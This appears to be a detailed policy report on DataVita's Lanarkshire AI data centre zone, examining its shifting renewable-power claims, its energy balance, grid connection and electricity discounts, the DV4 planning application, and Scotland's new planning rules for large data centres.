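A government spokesman said in July that renewables would still meet the site's needs "overwhelmingly". The UK government used the same word in its August press release about the loan, citing "Scotland's low-carbon energy mix", but no longer mentioned on-site power. The Scottish National Investment Bank also cited the site's connection to that mix. The August promise was much weaker than January's, because Scotland would have the same energy mix even if DataVita built no turbines. Low-carbon electricity also includes nuclear power, which isn't renewable.

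In September DataVita applied for permission to build DV4. Scottish Construction Now reported that the building would run on "100% renewable electricity backed by certificated Scottish generation", but did not mention private wires.

The latest change came in November. The Guardian reported that the grid would supply all the site's electricity, under an agreement to buy renewable power, and that DataVita might connect wind and solar farms directly in future. *DataVita changes power plan for AI center in Scotland*, from the Ukrainian news site UA.News, summarises the Guardian's report but does not name a generator or give a price or signing date for the agreement. The DV4 application is consistent with the November plan but does not confirm it, since a company can buy certified renewable electricity with or without a private wire.

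DataVita says its commitment to renewable energy has not changed and denies that it misrepresented its intentions. CMS's *Scotland’s AI data centre ambitions face potential pause* (2026) notes that the Guardian had accused it of this in July. There is no public evidence that DataVita never meant to build the wind and solar farms, but it presented an uncertain plan as settled, and the claim that the site would generate more than it used does not fit the company's own figures.

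### The energy balance

DataVita forecasts that the site will draw 1.15 times the power used by its computers, so the full 500 MW of computing would draw 575 MW. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about 5.0 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 5.0 billion kilowatt-hours.

Wind and solar farms generate much less electricity over a year than they would if they always ran at maximum output. The share of that maximum they actually generate is called the load factor, and it is typically about 27% for British onshore wind and about 10% for solar.

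| | Maximum or full load | Average | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, including cooling | 575 MW | 575 MW | 5.04 TWh |
| Wind farms at 27% | 800 MW | 216 MW | 1.89 TWh |
| Solar farms at 10% | 400 MW | 40 MW | 0.35 TWh |
| Shortfall | | 319 MW | About 2.8 TWh |

The wind and solar farms would supply about 44% of the electricity. A gigawatt of wind with no solar would supply slightly more, 2.4 TWh or 47%.

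The January claim does not hold even under more favourable assumptions. New turbines on a windy hill can reach a load factor of 40%, which would raise the share to 63%. To generate as much electricity as the site uses, the wind farms would need a load factor of about 67%, far more than onshore turbines achieve. Data centres rarely run at full load all year, but average use would have to fall below half of full load for the wind farms to match it.

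Two published comparisons with household use also suggest that the promised renewables would supply less than 500 MW on average. The Guardian said they would meet the needs of roughly 800,000 Scottish homes, while the UK government has described 500 MW as enough for 2 million homes. Some press reports compared the 1 GW to a nuclear reactor, but a reactor of that size runs most of the time, so it would produce around three times as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of onshore wind.

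The promise would have been achievable for a smaller site. The same wind and solar farms could match the yearly use of about 220 MW of computing, which is more than the combined 160 MW reported for CoreWeave's project (40 MW) and DV4 (120 MW). DataVita could therefore have exported more electricity than it used for some years, provided it built the wind and solar farms before most of the data centres.

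DataVita has also relaxed its efficiency target. In January it forecast an overhead of 1.15 for the zone, but it now aims for less than 1.25 at DV4. If the whole site ran at 1.25, it would need 625 MW and use about 5.5 TWh a year.

### Electricity on calm days

Even if the wind and solar farms generate enough power over a year, the site can go long periods without enough. On a bright, windy day, the wind farms might produce 720 MW and the solar farms 200 MW, which would leave 345 MW to export. On a calm winter evening, the wind farms might produce 40 MW and the solar farms nothing, which would leave the site 535 MW short.

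DataVita planned batteries but did not publish their size. A battery storing 1,000 megawatt-hours, large by British standards, would cover that shortfall for less than two hours. Covering a full day would take nearly 13 times as much storage, and calm winter weather can last several days.

Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *Hyperscale AI data centres briefing and recommendations* (2026) argues that data centres cannot run on renewables alone because they need power day and night. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland made the same point when she criticised DataVita's November plan. This is true of a site with only its own wind, solar and a few hours of batteries, but Scotland's grid can also draw on hydro and nuclear power, and on imports from England, where gas often makes up for low wind output.

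The data centres will have backup generators, but these are for power cuts. DataVita says Chapelhall has not lost its grid supply in more than ten years, and that DV1's generators have run for one unplanned hour in that time (Salivio, 2026, *DataVita seeks approval for third Chapelhall data centre*). The DV4 generators would burn HVO, a renewable diesel substitute. Running them through every calm spell would be expensive and add to local air pollution.

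### Waiting for a grid connection

If the grid supplies all the power, the site needs a much larger connection than if the grid only tops up the site's own generation. A developer applies, and the network companies work out which substations and lines they must build or strengthen. The developer then gets a place in the queue and a connection date. Prolific North puts the wait for new developments at eight to ten years, which would take a new applicant well past DataVita's 2030 target.

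AI Growth Zones are supposed to get priority for grid connections. CMS explains that they could take over capacity from projects that drop out of the queue. The UK government and the regulator Ofgem also plan to let developers build more of the high-voltage equipment themselves, then run it or transfer it to a network company. Both measures could save years, but giving one project priority can mean a longer wait for others, including housing developments and hospitals.

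Physical limits could also delay the site's grid connection, even if it moves up the queue. Head Topics reported that utility companies had told the consultants Frazer-Nash they could not quickly connect several very large users in areas where the grid is already under pressure. In July Data Centre Magazine reported that shortages of grid equipment had put the Lanarkshire timetable in doubt.

No connection agreement for the full 500 MW appears to be public. DV1 and DataVita's Glasgow data centre already run on grid power, and the company presumably arranged enough for DV3 before it started building. The uncertainty is mostly about grid power for DV4 and the much larger capacity planned after it.

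The change of plan may also affect the site's status as a growth zone, which depends on the site continuing to meet the criteria. Applicants could offer their own generation, which the system operator NESO calls a "behind-the-meter solution", instead of a secured grid connection. DataVita's application is still secret, so the public doesn't know which route the company used. If it relied on its own wind and solar farms, it is no longer following the plan that ministers approved, and ministers could reasonably ask for new evidence.

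### Switched-off wind farms and the electricity discount

Scotland often has more wind power than it can use, and the lines to England can carry only part of the surplus. On windy days, NESO therefore pays some Scottish wind farms to switch off and pays power stations south of the bottleneck to generate instead. These payments are called constraint costs. A data centre at Chapelhall, north of the bottleneck, could use some of the electricity that would otherwise go to waste.

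Scotland's surplus renewable power comes in bursts, while a data centre needs power all the time. In The Irish Times' *‘People are frightened’* (2026), John Underhill of the University of Aberdeen says that Scotland has 14 GW of renewable capacity but uses only 4 GW. The 10 GW difference is not always available. At a load factor of 27%, 14 GW of wind farms would average less than 4 GW even if nobody ever switched one off.

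Flexible customers are therefore more useful to the grid. NESO has designed a scheme for areas with these bottlenecks and is particularly looking for businesses that can vary their demand, such as hydrogen producers. An AI data centre could help by delaying some training until a windy night, but CoreWeave would have to leave expensive chips idle in the meantime. Neither CoreWeave nor DataVita has announced such an arrangement.

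The saving from using spare wind is also smaller than it appears from the payments to wind farms. NESO explains that these payments replace the subsidy that wind farms lose when they switch off. Suppose a wind farm receives £50 for not generating a megawatt-hour. If a data centre uses that electricity, NESO saves the £50, but consumers may pay a similar subsidy because the wind farm is now generating. The main saving is then the cost of the power that would have replaced the wind farm's output.

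The UK government wants to pass some of the expected savings to data centres in growth zones. From April 2027, a Scottish zone could get a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour (2.4p per kilowatt-hour) on electricity from the grid. CMS's *Scotland's AI Data Centre Surge* (2026) links the discount to the planned reform of constraint costs.

At full load, the discount would be worth about £121 million a year to the Lanarkshire site. It applies only to grid electricity, so DataVita's change of plan could increase the cost of the discount. If the site had used all the output of the promised wind and solar farms, it would have bought about 2.8 TWh a year from the grid and received a discount of £67 million. Taking all its electricity from the grid would increase the discount by as much as £54 million a year.

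Other customers need not lose money if the data centres reduce constraint costs by at least as much as the discount. Otherwise, taxpayers or other electricity customers would have to make up the difference, and CMS does not say which. The discount would apply in every hour, but the savings arise only when there is a bottleneck. If there were a bottleneck a quarter of the time, each megawatt-hour used in those hours would have to save £96 to justify a discount of £24 per megawatt-hour all year.

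Even with the discount, grid electricity may cost far more than DataVita forecast. Craig Melson of the trade body techUK told members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs) that energy for a 100 MW data centre could cost more than £200 million in the UK, against about £60 million in Sweden (Meighan, *Data centre ‘misinformation’ has overblown concerns, MSPs told*). If the UK figure is a yearly bill at full load, it works out at about 23p per kilowatt-hour. The discount would cut that to just over 20p, about twice the 10p DataVita gave as its upper limit in January.

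For the full site, the difference would be around £500 million a year. Melson's figure may be too high, since his members want cheaper electricity, and DataVita might negotiate a better price. But private wires were attractive partly because they avoid many of the charges for using the public network. Grid power will make it harder for Lanarkshire to compete on cost with sites in Sweden or the United States.

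### What counts as renewable electricity

DataVita could describe its electricity as renewable under any of the arrangements it has announced, but they have different effects:

| Arrangement | What DataVita has to do | Supply on a calm evening | New wind or solar farms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private wire | Connect generators directly to the site | Batteries, then the grid | Yes, if it connects new ones |
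| Power purchase agreement | Sign a long-term contract with a generator | The grid | Only if the contract helps to finance them |
| Certificates | Buy proof of renewable generation elsewhere | The grid | Probably few |
| Average Scottish mix | Connect to the grid | The grid | No |

A power purchase agreement is mainly a financial contract. The generator feeds electricity into the grid, the customer takes electricity out elsewhere, and nobody can trace one to the other. One example involves a London data centre that hosts CoreWeave's chips. Its owner, Global Switch, agreed to buy 70 gigawatt-hours a year from a Welsh wind farm until 2033, according to DCNN's *RWE sustainably powers Global Switch’s London DC*.

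The contract would cover less than 4% of the London site's electricity if the site used all 224 MW of its secured power. The Lanarkshire site would need about 72 contracts of that size to match its full yearly use. The wind farm opened in 2018, eight years before the contract began, so it was not built because of the contract.

DataVita could sign a more useful agreement with a wind farm that isn't yet built. A developer with a guaranteed buyer can borrow more easily, just as DataVita could borrow against CoreWeave's lease. The agreement could also require the generator to match the site's consumption hour by hour instead of over a year. It is hard to judge how much the agreement would do for the climate without knowing whether DataVita will ask for a new wind farm or hourly matching.

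Certificates are weaker evidence because generators can sell them separately from the power. A generator receives one for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it produces. Suppliers match certificates to their customers' use over a year, so a certificate for wind power generated in autumn can cover electricity used on a calm winter evening.

The government's August wording sets the lowest standard. By counting Scotland's average electricity mix, ministers could call almost any building in the country overwhelmingly renewable. The average is also a poor guide to the effect of a large new customer. At 575 MW, the site would add about 14% to Scotland's winter peak demand, which Stop Climate Chaos Scotland puts at 4,000 MW. On a calm evening, much of the extra electricity could come from gas.

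At DataVita's January figure of 5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the full site would cause about 25,000 tonnes of emissions a year. DataVita said that rate was 97% below London's average, which implies about 167 grams for London. At London's rate, the site would cause about 840,000 tonnes a year. Scotland's grid is cleaner than London's, so the true figure should be below 840,000 tonnes, but it is probably above 25,000.

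Other users will also want Scotland's wind power. Wim Vanderbauwhede, a professor at the University of Glasgow, told MSPs that Scotland will need most of its renewable electricity for transport and heating as these switch away from fossil fuels. He recommended capping data centres at 500 MW. If he meant the national total, the Lanarkshire zone would use up the whole allowance.

### The effect on household bills

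Melson told the same parliamentary committee that it was "misinformation" to say data centres would raise household bills, although he accepted that this had happened in parts of North America. Andrew Weir, who runs the Scottish technology trade body ScotlandIS, said he could not "guarantee" that bills would not rise, but that many other factors affect them.

Stop Climate Chaos Scotland expects the cost of new energy infrastructure to raise bills, citing experience in Ireland and the United States. Some Scottish Government officials had similar worries. Head Topics reports that a deputy director for domestic climate change warned that local people could suffer most from higher prices and see little benefit.

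Both outcomes are possible because a large data centre affects bills in several ways. It pays network charges, which spreads the network's fixed costs over more electricity. It can also reduce constraint costs on windy days. But if it needs expensive new lines and pays only part of their cost, other customers pay the rest. Its demand can also raise the wholesale price by bringing more expensive power stations into use. Britain has a single wholesale price, so that increase would affect households in Cornwall as much as those in Airdrie.

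The Lanarkshire site alone probably won't change household bills much. Its 5 TWh is less than 2% of Britain's yearly electricity use. If the discount produced no savings and households paid the whole £121 million, it would cost each of Britain's roughly 28 million households a little over £4 a year. New grid connections could add to this cost, but nobody has published an estimate for Lanarkshire.

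Building every proposed data centre in Scotland could have a much larger effect. The Scottish Greens warn in *Stop Larbert hyperscale data centre* of up to £300 a year extra per household, but give no source. Alejandro Gallego Schmid, a sustainability researcher at the University of Manchester, told MSPs that the 9 GW of proposed data centres would use nine times as much electricity as all Scottish households. Melson said that companies had submitted duplicate applications, which inflates the total, so the £300 figure is a poor guide to what households will pay.

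## The next data centre and Scotland's planning rules (July to December 2026)

In early September 2026 DataVita applied to build DV4, a data centre about three times DV1's permitted size. North Lanarkshire Council had not announced a decision by early December. Meanwhile, the Scottish Parliament rejected a moratorium on large data centres, but ministers introduced a rule that probably requires DataVita to produce a full environmental impact assessment. National planning guidance is due on 8 December. About two-thirds of the 500 MW planned for the zone still has no planning application.

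### The DV4 application

The site is at Lancaster Avenue in Chapelhall, beside DV1 and DV3. The formal applicant is HFD Renewables, part of the group that owns DataVita. Data Centre Review reports a target of 120 MW, while Action to Protect Rural Scotland's *Data Centre Map* (2026) gives 100 to 125 MW.

DataVita plans to spend £849.6 million over two years of construction. According to Salivio, DataVita expects local suppliers to win at least 40% of the capital contracts, a share that could be worth about £340 million, but it has not said what counts as local. The planned spending comes to about £7 million per megawatt, which is far too little to include AI chips, so the 40% presumably covers only the building and its power and cooling equipment.

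The council would collect more than £30 million in business rates over 25 years. DataVita has also proposed a community fund of £75 million over 15 years, the first indication of how much a data centre in the zone might pay. At 120 MW, that is about £42,000 per megawatt a year. The £543 million fund announced in January would need about £72,000 per megawatt a year, even if all 500 MW ran for the full 15 years. At DV4's rate, 500 MW would raise only about £310 million over that period. It is unclear whether the £75 million counts towards the £543 million.

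HFD held four public events between 12 May and 24 June, according to Public Notice Portal's *Chapelhall, North Lanarkshire* (2026). DataVita then announced changes to its plans, none of which reduces the data centre's capacity. It lowered the building's maximum height from 30 to 26 metres, still roughly nine storeys, and moved the plant equipment to the south side, away from nearby homes. It plans to plant about 1,000 metres of hedgerow, at least double the length it will remove. It is also studying a community garden with a greenhouse warmed by surplus heat, an idea that came from residents, according to Project Scotland's *DataVita submits plans for new data centre at Chapelhall*.

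Comments at those events did not count as formal objections, so to object, residents had to write to the council after DataVita applied. No count of objections to DV4 appears to be public. The 1,000 MW Chapelcross proposal in southern Scotland had drawn more than 10,000 representations by mid-November, according to Voltgrid News' *Chapelcross 1 GW Data Center* (2026).

### What permission in principle would allow

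DataVita has asked for permission in principle for DV4, as it did for DV3. If the council grants it, the council can no longer refuse DV4 on the grounds that a data centre doesn't belong on the site, though it would still have to approve the design before building starts. DataVita could show the permission to lenders and customers before paying for a detailed design.

The coalition Stop Climate Chaos Scotland argued in a 2026 letter to ministers, *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres*, that many in-principle applications contain too little detail to judge, and asked for full applications instead. DataVita did submit technical assessments of noise, air quality, transport, flood risk, ecology and other subjects. For air quality, it modelled every standby generator at DV1, DV3 and DV4 running at once during a 72-hour emergency. These studies are useful, but at this stage they rely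 on assumptions about equipment that the company may later change.

DV4 also needs approvals outside the planning system. Its generators would need a permit from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA). According to SEPA's *Data centres in Scotland*, a data centre's generating station may also need consent from Scottish ministers if it exceeds 50 MW. Generators able to back up 120 MW of computing would exceed that threshold, so DV4 may need this consent, though DataVita has mentioned only the SEPA permit. The large wind and solar farms in DataVita's earlier power plan would also have needed ministers' consent.

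### South Langridge Farm and the rest of the 500 MW

HFD has given the council a pre-application notice for a separate data centre at South Langridge Farm, near Newhouse, a few miles from Chapelhall. According to STV News' *Data centre plans for land near farm as council given notice*, the scheme also includes other buildings, a substation and batteries, although the batteries may come under a separate application. HFD planned public events for April and June.

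Action to Protect Rural Scotland, the countryside charity that Kat Jones runs, calls this scheme DV6 and lists its size as unknown. In mid-August HFD had not yet asked the council whether the scheme needed an environmental impact assessment. No planning application for the farm appears to have followed by early December.

| Planning stage | Projects | Capacity | Share of 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
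| Permission, at least in principle | DV1 expansion and DV3 | About 40 MW | 8% |
| Application under consideration | DV4 | About 120 MW | 24% |
| No application | South Langridge Farm and anything else | About 340 MW | 68% |

The first row uses Invest Glasgow's figure for the CoreWeave project. The upper estimate from the announced budget, about 64 MW, would raise the share to 13%. It is also unclear whether DataVita counts DV1's original 24 MW towards the 500 MW. Under any of these assumptions, most of the planned capacity has no planning application.

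### From a party vote to new planning rules

Scottish planning policy already favours some data centres. The National Planning Framework, which guides councils' decisions, treats "green data centres" as a national development. SPICe Spotlight (2026), from the Scottish Parliament's research service, explains that objectors to a national development can challenge the details but not the need for it. The framework does not define "green". In June the first minister, John Swinney, described a green data centre as one "approved with due account taken of the environmental implications". This is circular, because councils need the definition before they decide whether to approve a data centre.

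In July the National Council of the Scottish National Party (SNP), which governs Scotland, backed a motion for a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, according to CMS's *Scotland's data centre boom* (2026). "Hyperscale" has no formal definition but usually means a very large facility with thousands of servers. The motion was party policy and did not change the planning rules.

A moratorium would not necessarily have banned applications. Scottish ministers could have treated data centres as they treat fracking and new coal mines, under a policy of "no support". Developers can still apply for those projects, but a council that wants to approve one must first notify ministers, who can take over the decision and refuse permission.

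They chose a milder measure, which from 17 August required councils to notify ministers of any data centre application above 50 MW within seven days of validating it (accepting it as complete). In Simpson's *Planning - Notification Direction Letter* (2026), the Scottish Government's chief planner told councils that the purpose was "strategic oversight and monitoring". Ministers can take over an important application, but the letter contains no instruction to delay or refuse applications.

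Ministers went further on 16 September, when the Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) required an environmental impact assessment for new data centres above 50 MW. Until then, each council had decided whether a project needed one. Action to Protect Rural Scotland found that councils had made this decision for 16 projects and required no assessment for nine of them, including DV4. Ministers had already overturned three of those nine decisions, all in Edinburgh and Fife.

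The same day, the Scottish Parliament debated a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, which the Scottish Greens wanted to last until Scotland had a national strategy and updated guidance. Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, replied that a moratorium would "send the wrong message" to investors. LBC's *MSPs reject moratorium on data centres as minister vows new guidance* reports that members voted by 72 to 32, with 16 abstentions, for a government amendment promising guidance by the end of the year. They also passed a Labour amendment calling for planning decisions to wait for the guidance.

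The two votes explain why people describe the result differently. LBC reported that the parliament had rejected a moratorium, while *Parliament votes to pause data centre applications until guidance is in place* (Jones, 2026) presented the result as a victory for campaigners.

The UK government has moved in the opposite direction. About a week before the debate, Andy Burnham ruled out a UK-wide halt, arguing that data centres attract other investment and that AI Growth Zones are important for economic growth, according to ITPro's *Scotland promises greater scrutiny of hyperscale data center applications*. In October his government proposed a "presumption of consent" for data centres in its national system for major projects. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) says refusal would be unlikely in "all but exceptional circumstances". The proposal would not help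 DV4, because Scotland runs its own planning system.

### What is paused, and whether DV4 is caught

No public rule prevents North Lanarkshire Council from deciding on DV4. Goodlad told the parliament only that council decisions before the guidance were "highly unlikely", although ITPro reported that there would be none. Votes of this kind express the parliament's view and do not bind councils. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland wrote to Goodlad on 29 September to ask how the pause would work. The coalition thought the delay at Larbert, where a decision on a 300 MW project was due within days, relied on a voluntary agreement between the council and the developer.

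The pause probably hasn't delayed DataVita much. A decision would normally come four months after the application, which Data Centre Review put at around the turn of the year, and the guidance should be out by then. Data Centre Review also said DV4 could open by 2029 if construction began soon after approval.

The environmental assessment is a bigger risk to that timetable. DataVita applied about ten days before the new rule, so DV4 avoids the assessment only if the rule is limited to new applications. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland read the text that way. Goodlad said that the rule covered projects already in the planning system. *New Direction For Data Centres In Scotland*, a legal article on Mondaq, concludes the same because the rule has no transitional terms for existing applications. This broader reading seems more likely to prevail, particularly since the minister shares it.

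| Measure | What it requires | Does it apply to DV4? |
|---|---|---|
| August direction | The council must notify ministers within seven days | Yes |
| September direction | The developer must submit an environmental impact assessment | Very probably |
| Labour amendment | Decisions should wait for national guidance | Yes, but it does not bind the council |
| December guidance | The council should take it into account | Yes, if it decides after publication |

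Neither the council nor DataVita appears to have announced whether the company is now preparing an assessment. DataVita could reuse much of its technical work, but the public would need time to comment on the new report. At Chapelcross, for example, comments on the environmental report closed two weeks after comments on the application.

Action to Protect Rural Scotland called DV4's environmental assessment "totally inadequate", according to Data Centre Review. The group was presumably criticising the separate technical studies, since its own map shows that the council did not require a full assessment. A full assessment normally has to consider a project's combined effects with other existing or approved developments. It would improve the evidence on the combined effects of DV1, DV3 and DV4, but it might leave out nearby rival schemes that do not yet have permission.

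DV1 and DV3 are unlikely to be affected. The August direction covers applications for full permission or permission in principle, and both buildings already have at least permission in principle. For the same reason, if DV4 gets permission in principle, the council would not have to notify ministers again when DataVita submits the details, so ministers who want to intervene have a good reason to do so at this stage.

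DataVita could appeal against a refusal, as the developer of a proposed data centre at South Gyle has done. Edinburgh councillors refused that project permission in principle, against the advice of the council's chief planning officer. Scottish ministers took over the appeal because it raises questions about how the National Planning Framework applies to hyperscale data centres. The South Gyle decision might settle some of the same questions before any appeal by DataVita.

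### Land, noise, water and demand

Residents near Chapelhall fear that the data centres will change the countryside around their homes, bring construction noise and strain local water and energy supplies, according to IBTimes UK's *North Lanarkshire Residents Fear Rural Life Will Be Destroyed*. Thousands of people marched in Edinburgh on 14 November over similar worries elsewhere, with support from more than 80 groups, according to LBC's *Thousands march through Edinburgh in protest against AI centres*.

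The objection about land is weak against DV3, which stands on 1.8 hectares of cleared industrial ground, but much stronger against the wider plan. Scottish Business News' *Planned £8.2 billion data centre campus faces scrutiny over environmental impact* describes campaigners' concern about the green belt, which makes up most of the 212 hectares in DataVita's January notices. South Langridge Farm would also extend development well beyond the existing campus.

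Noise depends mainly on equipment that DataVita has yet to choose. Moving the plant to the south of DV4 should reduce noise at the nearest homes. The standby generators should rarely run outside tests, but cooling equipment runs day and night. The council could set a noise limit as a condition of permission in principle, then check the final design against it. This would protect residents better than a promise about the layout, provided someone measures the noise after the building opens.

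Water is a smaller problem at Chapelhall than the general debate suggests. In March, a Scottish Government official warned that a "water hungry data centre" could harm other industries and that parts of Scotland already face shortages because of climate change, according to LBC's *‘Significant impacts and risks’ from data centres, government official cautions*. But DV4 would use a sealed cooling loop that does not evaporate water, and DataVita aims to use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

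At full load, 120 MW of computing would then use up to 144,000 litres of water a day. That is about one and a half times what Scottish Water says the country's 13 operating data centres use together, so January's promise of "near-zero" consumption was optimistic. But it is less than 0.01% of the water Scottish Water supplies each day, and even 500 MW at the same rate would use only about 600,000 litres, or 0.04%. A local shortage of pipes or treated water could still cause trouble, and DataVita should be able to say whether that is a risk at this site.

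The strongest objection is to the data centres' combined demand for electricity. Action to Protect Rural Scotland estimates that those in the planning system or in consultation total about 7,300 MW, compared with Scotland's winter peak of just over 4,000 MW. DV4's 120 MW is 3% of that peak, and a council considering it alone could reasonably conclude that the effect is manageable, but twenty councils or applicants could each make the same argument. Patrick Harvie of the Scottish Greens said that planning guidance would never be enough to let councils decide how much data centre capacity Scotland needs.

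This problem is acute in North Lanarkshire, where other developers have proposed 550 MW at Ravenscraig, 500 MW near Plains and 400 MW near Newhouse. With DataVita's 500 MW, the total is 1,950 MW, nearly half of Scotland's peak demand. The council can judge each scheme's effect on its neighbours, but it cannot work out which schemes the national grid could best accommodate.

### How many proposals are real

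Industry figures reply that most of these data centres will never be built. According to Meighan, Craig Melson of techUK told a Scottish Parliament committee on 5 November that companies were "trying it on" with duplicate applications because they feared some would fail. Danny Quinn of DataVita expects the "vast majority" of recent proposals in Scotland to come to nothing.

Campaigners' own records partly support them. In mid-August, only four of the 21 sites that Action to Protect Rural Scotland had found in the planning system had reached the application stage. One developer, Apatura, was behind ten of the 21. The charity had also removed two very large schemes, at Dunoon and Irvine, from its list as unlikely to go ahead. Its total of 7,300 MW is therefore a poor forecast of future demand, although it is a fair measure of what communities are being asked to consider.

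DV4 is more credible than most of these schemes. DataVita has run DV1 for a decade, is building DV3 next door and has shown that it can raise money. But it has not named a customer for DV4, whereas CoreWeave had leased all the new space at DV1 and DV3 before the banks lent. The 340 MW with no planning application is closer to the speculation that Quinn criticises. If DataVita treats that capacity as certain when it promotes the zone, it can't expect objectors to ignore it.

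Ministers' main argument is that investors can choose other countries. Stephen Flynn said on 4 December that there was "no standstill" in data centre investment worldwide, and cited Scotland's renewable energy, water and brownfield land. The trade body ScotlandIS has also warned that long delays could discourage investors, according to Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *SNP tightens scrutiny of Scotland's AI data centre boom*. In Lanarkshire, the £849.6 million for DV4 is the money most exposed to delay. But a few months of environmental assessment seems unlikely to drive away a company with two data centres beside the site, especially as the grid connection could take longer.

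### The guidance due on 8 December

Goodlad is due to present the national guidance to the Scottish Parliament on Tuesday 8 December, according to LBC's *AI data centres offer ‘huge economic opportunity’ for Scotland, says Flynn*. ITPro had expected it early in 2027. In *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains*, the Labour MP Scott Arthur (2026) expects the guidance to define a green data centre. That definition could matter more to DV4 than any change made since July.

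If DV4 qualifies as green, and therefore as a national development, objectors can no longer argue that Scotland doesn't need it. The council would also have to hold a hearing for DataVita and objectors before deciding, as the planning authority must at Chapelcross. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland wants to stop any hyperscale project from qualifying this way. It points out that the framework mentions green data centres only in connection with fibre broadband, and argues that the term should cover small facilities that support the network.

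DataVita says that DV4 meets the Scottish Government's existing recommendations on renewable power, energy efficiency, low water use and reuse of heat. Its case is good on water and reasonable on efficiency. It relies on certificates for Scottish renewable generation to meet the power criterion, so a requirement to finance new wind farms or match its electricity use with renewable supply hour by hour would be much harder to meet. DataVita has included heat recovery equipment in the design and is in talks about supplying the planned replacement for Monklands hospital and the neighbouring BioCity campus, but neither has publicly agreed to take any heat.
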